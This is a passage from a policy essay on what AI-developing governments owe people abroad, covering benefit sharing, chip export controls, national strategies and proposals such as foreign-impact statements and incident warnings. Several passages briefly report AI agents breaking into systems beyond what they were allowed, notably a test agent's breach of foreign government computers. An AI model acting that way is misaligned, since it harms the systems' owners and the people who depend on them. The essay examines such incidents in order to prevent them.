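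Money is the most flexible benefit to share, since the recipients can spend it on AI or on clean water. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, companies would promise to give away part of any future profits above some enormous threshold. The promise costs little while such profits are unlikely, but a company may regret it if they arrive. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns but dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Governments could instead tax AI profits and spend more on aid, or pay into a global fund like the one the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes setting up such funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. But rich countries have a discouraging record of giving. Only five of 31 met the UN's aid target in 2023.

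A government that doubts it owes people abroad anything might still share the benefits of AI as part of a bargain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares this with the Nagoya Protocol, an agreement under which countries that provide genetic resources get part of the benefits from using them. The United States could offer other countries access to its models if they adopt safety rules. Even Bolivia's adoption of such rules would be valuable to the United States, because a pathogen made there with AI would threaten Americans too. But people would get only what their government can negotiate, which may be much less than they need.

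Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access can spread dangerous capabilities as well as benefits. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall them if someone discovers that the model can help make biological weapons. Sharing the means of building advanced AI could also bring more competitors into the race to build it, and each might cut corners on safety. Dennis and colleagues think the harm could outweigh the benefits and might fall hardest on poorer countries, which have fewer resources to deal with an epidemic or a cyberattack.

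This warning applies mainly to powerful models that anyone can download and to large amounts of unsupervised computing power. A developer that provides access through an API can restrict what people do with the model, and a program that forecasts crop yields would be of little use to a terrorist. Giving cash is safer still. So a government that withholds its best biology model for safety reasons may still owe poorer countries the medicines discovered with it, or the money to buy them. Of these ways to share the benefits, voters and shareholders are most likely to resist sending money.

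### Chip export controls

Export controls on AI chips raise the opposite question, because the US government is stopping people abroad from buying something they want. A similar argument took place in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration debated for years whether to let India buy a supercomputer, since India had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union. According to The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*, the administration eventually licensed the sale of a mid-powered Cray.

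In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have limited chip exports to all but 18 countries. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would keep the technology from adversaries "while we continue to broadly share the benefits with partner countries" (quoted in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence*, 2025). The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Its replacement, which took effect on 19 November, applies to fewer countries but also covers how data centres use the chips.

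The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the restricted countries as Macau and those under an American arms embargo, which include China, North Korea, Haiti and the Central African Republic. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements. About 40 other countries already faced such controls, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

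The Commerce Department's reason is that Chinese companies can get round a ban on buying chips by renting them in a third country. American officials fear that China could use the computing power for weapons, cyberattacks and spying. They say the five newly listed countries pose a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion, and there is some evidence for this. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* quotes an adviser to AI companies as saying that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese firms in the past two years had passed through Southeast Asia. If the controls also kept dangerous capabilities from spreading, people in Thailand would be safer too, so even a cosmopolitan might support them.

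However, the rule burdens many people nobody suspects of wrongdoing. The same adviser expected new projects to be delayed by months, and said those affected would include telecoms firms, research institutes and national AI projects. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, pointed out that most chips sold through Singapore never enter the country. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales but used only 1 per cent of the chips.

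*Silicon Borders*, which predates the new rule, gives three reasons why controls like these may be unjust. First, trade should offer fair gains to everyone who takes part, and poorer countries start behind. Second, the controls are coercive, so the United States should be able to justify them to the people they restrict. Third, computing power is becoming as necessary to an economy as energy, so everyone in an interdependent world has some claim to it.

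Statists reply that refusing to sell somebody something isn't governing him, but this reply is weaker against the new rule than against older controls. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can become subject to the rule if a data centre starts serving different customers. The United States is therefore telling a Malaysian company whom it may serve with equipment the company already owns in Malaysia. This falls short of governing Malaysia, but the United States does owe Malaysians a justification for it.

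National security can justify export controls on chips if the controls work and no less restrictive measure would be enough. The Cairo Review doubts that they work, because Nvidia has designed weaker chips to comply with earlier limits and China now has more reason to make its own. It concludes that the United States should limit the controls to truly strategic technology and check whether they achieve their purpose.

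A gentler approach seems possible for some of the countries on the list. Wong said that Singapore tracks the chips used there and would help American officials inspect them. The 2025 rule let universities and research organisations place small orders without a licence, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the new rule removed the exception for small amounts of computing power. Restoring that exception for the five countries would probably do little harm to security. Officials review licence applications case by case, so they could also approve harmless ones quickly.

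The exemption for American companies is harder to judge. They answer to American courts, which makes them easier to police, but the exemption also gives Thai firms a reason to rent from an American cloud provider instead of buying their own chips. If the US government wants to show that the rule is about security and not market share, it could offer the same terms to any foreign company that accepts the same inspections. Foreign governments and companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect.

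## How national AI strategies could include duties to people abroad

A Thai university can object to the new chip rule during its comment period, but the priorities behind such rules come from national AI strategies, which governments write mainly with their own citizens in mind. If a government accepts that it owes something to people abroad, its strategy is a sensible place to say so, because officials consult the strategy when safety conflicts with speed or market share.

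### Five official texts

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens by placing the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance". In the chapter on diplomacy and security, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration wants allies to adopt American chips, models and standards so that they don't buy from rivals. It recommends using tools such as secondary tariffs to press allies that sell adversaries what the United States won't.

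Parts of the plan would still protect people abroad. Government scientists would test whether the most capable models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Laboratories with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the United States would encourage other countries to adopt similar checks. Screening that stops a terrorist from obtaining a pathogen protects people in other countries as well as Americans. But the administration justifies the tests as vital for "national defense and homeland security", which gives officials no reason to act on a danger that threatens only foreigners.

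The White House accord of September 2026 sounds more generous. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's aim of "a positive future for the American people and the world". The six signatories promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. They also promised to ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a description that fits the Medicare breach. However, each auditor reports to the company's own board, and nobody has to tell the owner of a hacked system about the breach. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord is voluntary and specifies no common testing method. Each company also accepts responsibility for "its own technology", so the commitment is agent-relative. Apart from meeting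 to agree on standards, no signatory has to do anything about another company's models.

China published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* in Shanghai three days after the American plan. It describes AI as a potential "international public good" and calls for helping poorer countries with infrastructure, training and access. Its language is much friendlier than the American plan's, but the comparison is slightly unfair because the Chinese government wrote its plan for other governments, while the American plan consists mainly of instructions to American agencies. In its domestic AI plan of 2017, China set itself the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The 2025 plan also gives people abroad nothing they could demand from the Chinese government.

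The European Union's AI Act (2024) gives people protections they can demand, but mostly if they are in Europe. It covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and foreign systems whose output people use there. It doesn't generally cover a European company that sells only outside the EU. For example, the Act bans most systems that infer employees' emotions at work, but it doesn't seem to stop a French firm from selling one to employers in Bolivia. Bolivians may still benefit, since a developer that makes a model safer for European customers will often sell the same model everywhere.

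Singapore called its 2023 strategy "AI for the Public Good, for Singapore and the World". Its government wants AI to help solve problems such as global health and climate change. Singapore gives up little by including this concern for the world, because it has no frontier developers to restrain.

| Text | How people abroad mainly appear | Quotation |
|---|---|---|
| **United States, AI Action Plan (2025)** | Customers, allies and rivals | "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" |
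| **White House accord (2026)** | Beneficiaries | "the American people and the world" |
| **China, Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025)** | Beneficiaries | "international public good" |
| **European Union, AI Act (2024)** | Holders of claims, but only while in the EU | "affected persons that are located in the Union" |
| **Singapore, National AI Strategy 2.0 (2023)** | Beneficiaries | "for Singapore and the World" |

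People abroad are better off being treated as beneficiaries than as rivals, but beneficiaries still depend on someone else's goodwill. None of the five texts gives people outside the issuing country or bloc much of a claim against its government.

### What states have agreed together

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House account (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named using Trump's preferred term for AI, which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway'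 for advancing AI*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

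Guardrails agreed by the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, could protect people everywhere. But if the two countries owed these guardrails only to each other, they could relax them by mutual consent, and other countries, such as Bolivia, would have no grounds for complaint.

The United Nations gives the other governments a place to speak. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first dialogue in Geneva. The panel warned that governments that wait for clear evidence may act too late, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In November the dialogue's new co-chairs were preparing for the second meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation's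 *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

The UN's AI panel is allowed to assess risks but not to tell governments what to do about them. Oweke argues in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones. The panel may be most valuable to people abroad because it can estimate the danger from American and Chinese AI without being an agency of either government.

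On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that concern had risen after AI models hacked into public websites. He said 135 countries had mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September, up from about 50 a year earlier. The organisers didn't intend to negotiate rules. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that the summit ended with a call for governments to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks. Secretary-General Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the proposal.

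American support looks unlikely. In February the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described the president's science adviser as speaking for "the rejection of global governance". Trump has since opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced what lawyers generally call the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), while the United States has signed but not ratified it. According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and in September the EU's was still the only one. The treaty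 takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it can't enter into force before 2027.

Portfolio reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the Council of Europe's AI treaty "expressive hard law", because it is binding in form but so far works mostly as a signal. Even before they ratify it, signatories must avoid defeating its purpose, but this rules out little in practice. The EU's declaration, printed in Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, also limits what the treaty can do for people abroad. The EU undertakes to apply the treaty, through the AI Act, to private companies that sell or use AI systems within the EU, which does little for a Bolivian patient whose hospital buys a European system.

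A government that wants to do more for people abroad could add any of six measures to its national strategy without waiting for a treaty: a foreign-impact statement, a stated weight for foreign lives, a deadline for reporting incidents, a hearing for affected states, a compensation fund, and restraint that depends on what other states do.

### Counting effects abroad

The mildest of these reforms would require a government to find out how its AI policies affect people abroad. Before funding, licensing or clearing a large AI project, an agency would publish a foreign-impact statement describing the likely harms and benefits outside the country and the alternatives it had considered. This would carry out the duty to consider foreigners' interests that Benvenisti assigns to every government. A nationalist could accept it too, because a government that must not violate foreigners' basic rights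 needs to know whether a project would violate them. Someone who thought only citizens' interests mattered would see little point in the statement unless it also uncovered dangers to citizens.

In 1979 President Carter ordered American agencies to consider the environmental effects of their major actions abroad, but his order gave nobody a right to sue agencies that didn't. The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires member governments to notify another country of a project likely to do significant environmental damage there, and to let people in that country comment. Canada and most European states have joined.

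The main objection to AI impact statements is delay. In 2020 the White House Council on Environmental Quality found that an American environmental impact statement took four and a half years on average and ran to more than 600 pages. A frontier AI model would be long out of date by then. Congress has since set limits, usually two years and 150 pages, but an AI statement would need much tighter ones.

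A statement can list foreign deaths without saying how much they should count. The finance ministry could publish a weight, such as a tenth of a citizen's life, for agencies to use when they compare costs and benefits. Suppose extra safety tests on an American biology model would cost Americans $10 billion, mostly through delay, and would prevent 10,000 expected deaths in a pandemic. If the deaths would be spread evenly across the world's population, about 415 of the people saved would be American. At $7 million each, their lives are worth $2.9 billion, so the tests cost more than they are worth if only American lives count. The benefits exceed the costs if each of the 9,585 foreign lives counts for at least 11 per cent of an American one.

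A stated weight would serve the general duty to help people while allowing some partiality. Cosmopolitans would think 11 per cent far too low, but much better than nothing. Miller's nationalism permits governments to give compatriots extra weight when helping people, so he could accept such a weight for choosing between aid programmes, but he shouldn't accept it for deciding whether to endanger people. If the government licensed the biology model, a nationalist could reasonably say that it was exposing Bolivians to a danger it had helped to create, and that giving their lives less weight would only make this easier to justify. The weight should therefore apply only once a policy has met some minimum standard of safety for everyone.

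The closest precedent for weighting harm to people abroad is American practice on climate damage, which has switched between counting that harm in full and leaving it out of the main total. The strongest objection to publishing a weight is that any number below 100 per cent would be insulting. With a weight of 10 per cent, for example, an American ambassador would have to explain to Bolivians why each of them counts for a tenth of an American. But under the present guidance foreign lives count for nothing in the main total, which is worse, although no official has to say so. A range might be more tactful than a single number, and it would show which decisions depend on the weight.

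### Warning other states and hearing them

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government admitted it only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, states had agreed on a convention that requires a government to notify "forthwith" any country that may be affected by a nuclear accident. The United States, China and the Soviet Union all signed it.

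A similar rule for AI could require a company to warn an affected government within 72 hours of finding that its system had entered that country's computers or caused serious harm there. The company would also tell its own government, which would check that the warning had reached someone able to act on it. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, so under this rule the warning would have come about 26 days earlier. But because the deadline would start only when the company found the breach, the rule would also have given it a reason not to look. If companies also had to review the logs of every internet-connected test within two weeks, the Australian government would have known by about 6 July, 66 days earlier than it did.

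This is a directed duty, owed to the government whose systems the AI entered and to the people who depend on them. It is also agent-relative, since each company reports what its own system did. Every position discussed so far can accept it. Even Kennan could, because Americans would want the same warning from Beijing. The duty also has domestic precedents. OpenAI has urged other American states to align with California, New York and Illinois on reporting serious safety incidents, and Tech Policy Press describes a federal bill that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders of AI incidents. But a report to an American official doesn't protect anybody in Canberra unless the official passes it on. The new US-China channel may carry warnings between those two governments, but it doesn't include most of the world.

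The main objection is that an early warning can do damage. A hostile state could exploit a flaw that the victim's engineers hadn't yet fixed, and officials who received frequent false alarms would learn to ignore real ones. Sending the first warning privately to the affected government and publishing the details later would deal with most of the problem. It wouldn't help if the affected government was hostile and wanted to know what an American agent could break into.

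A hearing would take place before the host government approved a dangerous project, whereas a warning comes after something has gone wrong. Governments whose people might be in danger could submit evidence, and the host would have to answer it in writing. This would serve the duty to justify a risk to the people who will bear it. That duty is central to Benvenisti's view, and cosmopolitans would welcome the hearing. Statists needn't think this duty is owed to people abroad, since they hold that the strictest demands for justification arise between a state and the people it governs. Defenders of the national interest would worry that hearings give foreign governments a way to interfere.

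Trade law already gives foreign businesses this kind of hearing. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a government that plans a technical rule likely to affect trade significantly must usually notify other members and take their comments into account. If Australia proposed strict technical standards for imported AI products, the United States could often demand a chance to object on behalf of American exporters. Australia has no equivalent right when the United States decides not to impose safety standards on those exporters. People whose lives may be at risk seem to have at least as strong a claim to a hearing as businesses that might lose sales.

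Hearings would still favour governments with large embassies, and the Marshallese petitions showed that a government can listen politely and carry on. The host should at least have to assess the danger to countries that don't reply. A hearing with a written answer also leaves a record, which a foreign government can quote if the harm it warned about occurs.

### Paying and holding back

A compensation fund would help people abroad who were harmed despite these precautions. Developers above a certain size would pay into it in proportion to the computing power they used, and people injured abroad could claim without proving negligence. Since the money would come from the whole industry, a patient could be paid even if nobody could tell which company's model caused the harm. Judges from several countries should decide the claims. When the United States controlled both the rules and the budget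 for compensating the Marshallese, most of the property awards went unpaid.

The fund would serve the duty to repair harm and, less directly, the duty to compensate people for bearing a risk. Nationalists, statists and Goodin could all support it, because they already accept that a government that injures foreigners must repair the harm. A defender of the national interest might prefer the fund to unpredictable lawsuits in foreign courts.

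Oil shipping has had such a fund since the 1970s. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay levies, and the fund compensates victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance isn't enough. But when the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, only about €170 million was available for losses of well over €1 billion. An AI fund would fall much further short of the losses from a pandemic.

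The more basic objection is that companies may treat the levy as the price of permission to endanger people. The fund should therefore add to safety rules and never replace them. Guterres has proposed a different kind of global AI fund, which would pay for training and skills, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). That fund might prevent some injuries, but it wouldn't compensate anyone for them.

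The last option is for a government to limit dangerous AI development on condition that other states do the same. The strategy would name the limit, the states that had to match it and the evidence that would count as matching. For example, the United States might offer to stop training runs above a certain size until evaluators could show the resulting models were safe, if China accepted the same limit and inspections. The limit would lapse if either side broke it.

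This is the only one of the six that directly serves the agent-neutral aim of reducing catastrophes whoever causes them, because it is meant to change the rival's behavior too. It is also the easiest to defend to a national-interest government, because a mutual limit can leave its own citizens better off. Cosmopolitans should support it, but they may want a government to do more. They would also point out that a government should keep basic precautions even if its rival has none, just as a driver shouldn't speed past a school because other drivers do.

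President Kennedy used this method in June 1963. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't, and within two months the Americans, British and Soviets had signed a treaty banning such tests. France and China refused to join, and France went on testing in the air until 1974 and China until 1980, but the other three kept to the ban. It helped greatly that these tests were easy to detect, whereas a training run in an ordinary data centre is much harder to spot. This difficulty of verification is the main objection to conditional restraint on AI.

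### A statement for one training run

The foreign-impact statement is the easiest option to work through in detail, and the others could build on it. Suppose an American company plans to train the biology model from the earlier example using more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law.

The US government already reviews some models before their release. In June 2026 it effectively took two Anthropic models off the market until the company had strengthened their security, and it worked closely with OpenAI before the July launch of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reported. In early August, according to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for these reviews but declined to publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers consider people abroad. A review just before release is also too late for dangers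 that arise during testing. The government should therefore publish the first version of the statement before training begins, then update it before anyone connects the model to the internet and again before release.

The statement might cover the following:

1. What the company expects the model to be able to do, where its computers are, and who will have access to it at each stage.
2. How it could harm people abroad, for instance if a test agent broke into foreign computers, a terrorist got help with a pathogen, or thieves stole the model.
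3. How likely each of these harms is, how many people it might affect in the United States and elsewhere, and where the experts disagree.
4. Which of these dangers other governments could guard against themselves, and which only the United States could control.
5. What people abroad would gain from the model, and what they would lose if it came later.
6. What alternatives exist, including offline tests, restricted access, delay and cancellation, with the cost of each to Americans.
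7. Whom the company will contact in each country if something goes wrong.

The fourth item comes from Goodin's idea that people whom no other government can protect become everyone's responsibility. The seventh item would have helped in the Medicare case, when OpenAI sent its warning to an address meant for the public.

The company has to supply the technical facts, because nobody else has them, but it shouldn't write the assessment, because it wants to train the model. That job could go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that the Action Plan puts in charge of testing frontier models. The outside auditor required by the White House accord could check the company's evidence. The public version should leave out anything that would help someone build a weapon. Tech Policy Press similarly suggests that the existing reviews use public thresholds for deciding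 which models need a review and classified test benchmarks.

Any foreign government could respond within 30 days, and so could hospitals, scientists and ordinary people abroad, whose governments may not represent them. Many countries have few officials who could understand such a document. The UN-supported network of 27 AI training centres might help these countries reply, and the UN's scientific panel could comment on general methods for estimating the risks. China could respond to the public version like anyone else.

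The agency would have to answer the main criticisms before deciding whether to approve the run, attach conditions, postpone it or refuse. As the US Supreme Court said of environmental statements in 1989, the law requires agencies to consider the consequences but doesn't dictate the result. A president determined to approve the run could still do so after reading of 9,585 foreign deaths.

The statement might still change the decision by making officials look for alternatives. Suppose a foreign scientist suggests restricting the model's most dangerous biological functions to vetted laboratories. This would cost $1 billion and prevent 6,000 of the 10,000 expected deaths. About 249 of the people saved would be American, and saving them is worth $1.7 billion at the usual rate, so the restriction is worth its cost even if only American lives count. Officials who had considered only the $10 billion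 tests might have concluded that Americans should accept the whole risk.

But the cheaper measure would weaken the case for the full tests, which would then cost an extra $9 billion to prevent the remaining 4,000 deaths. The tests would be justified only if each foreign life counted for about 29 per cent of an American one, up from 11 per cent. So a government that adopted only the statement might protect people abroad from risks that are cheap to prevent, but not from those that are expensive to prevent.

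Publication would also have legal consequences. States must exercise due diligence over significant risks they know about, at least where the no-harm rule applies, and a government could hardly claim ignorance of a danger it had described in its own statement. This legal exposure is good for people abroad, but it gives officials a motive to keep the statement vague and reassuring. An independent auditor would help counter that, as would a rule that the statement include the views of scientists who disagree with it.

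### Whether rivals would exploit these duties

Bessent has argued that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Anyone who agrees will want to know how much each option would slow American laboratories down.

A 72-hour warning takes a few days of a security team's time and gives a rival no obvious advantage. A modest levy would raise costs slightly. A statement and a hearing with fixed deadlines could run while the company was still preparing its data and computers. A foreign government might submit a thousand pages of objections simply to cause trouble, but the agency could set a page limit and refuse to extend the deadline. A more serious risk is that a published statement would reveal how advanced a company was, so the detailed results should stay out of the public version.

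An agency that gives weight to foreign lives could delay AI much longer, and a reckless rival might use the delay to take the lead. If delay in California makes a catastrophe in Shanghai more likely, the agency also has to count the people that catastrophe would kill. Counting them might support less delay in some cases. Officials could also use this reasoning as an excuse to claim that every delay helps China, so they should have to publish their evidence for how the rival would respond.

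Conditional restraint has the worst record of cheating. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped nuclear tests in 1958, and the Soviets resumed them in 1961 after preparing in secret. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union then built an enormous secret weapons programme. An AI agreement that relied on trust would probably be broken too.

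The Action Plan recommends exploring ways to verify where advanced chips are, in order to enforce export controls. If such a method works, both countries could also use it to check each other's compliance by counting the chips in large data centres. Knowing where chips are doesn't show what they are computing, so inspectors would also need access to records and probably to staff. Until inspectors have that access, each side should limit only what the other can check.

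### Whether voters would reverse them

A US president can cancel any duty that an earlier president created by order. Trump rescinded President Biden's main order on AI in January 2025, and the guidance that let agencies count some effects abroad lasted little more than a year. Companies can abandon the White House accord even more easily because it isn't legally binding.

A statute would last longer. Congress passed the environmental law behind American impact statements in 1969, and it has bound every president since, although Congress and the courts have narrowed it. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a federal bill that Tech Policy Press describes, would require independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. A law like that could add a foreign-impact statement to the documents companies and officials must prepare. A rule giving weight to foreign lives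 would be more vulnerable, because an opponent could attack it in a single sentence. A compensation fund would have some protection once it held money under independent control, but a hostile Congress could stop the levies.

Other governments can also make reversal harder. At the Bridgetown summit, President Macron of France said by video that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and eleven AI leaders had signed the call by then. If enough large markets required prompt incident warnings, American companies would build the systems to send them and would have little reason to dismantle those systems after an election at home. Small markets have much less leverage unless they act together.

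Voters don't always oppose policies that would protect people abroad. KJZZ reports that voters from both parties showed in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited data-centre construction, and that Trump had insisted that regulation would help China before he announced the joint guardrails. He was also under pressure from a growing number of technology outages at home. People who lived through those outages may well support mandatory warnings and safety tests to protect themselves, and these measures would protect people abroad too.

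A government can't rely on that support for a weight on foreign lives, because the weight is meant to justify sacrifices that Americans wouldn't make for their own benefit. If voters rejected it after an open debate, the government would have to respect the law they made. But it would still owe people abroad an explanation for the risks it exposed them to, since American voters can't waive a Bolivian's claim not to be endangered.
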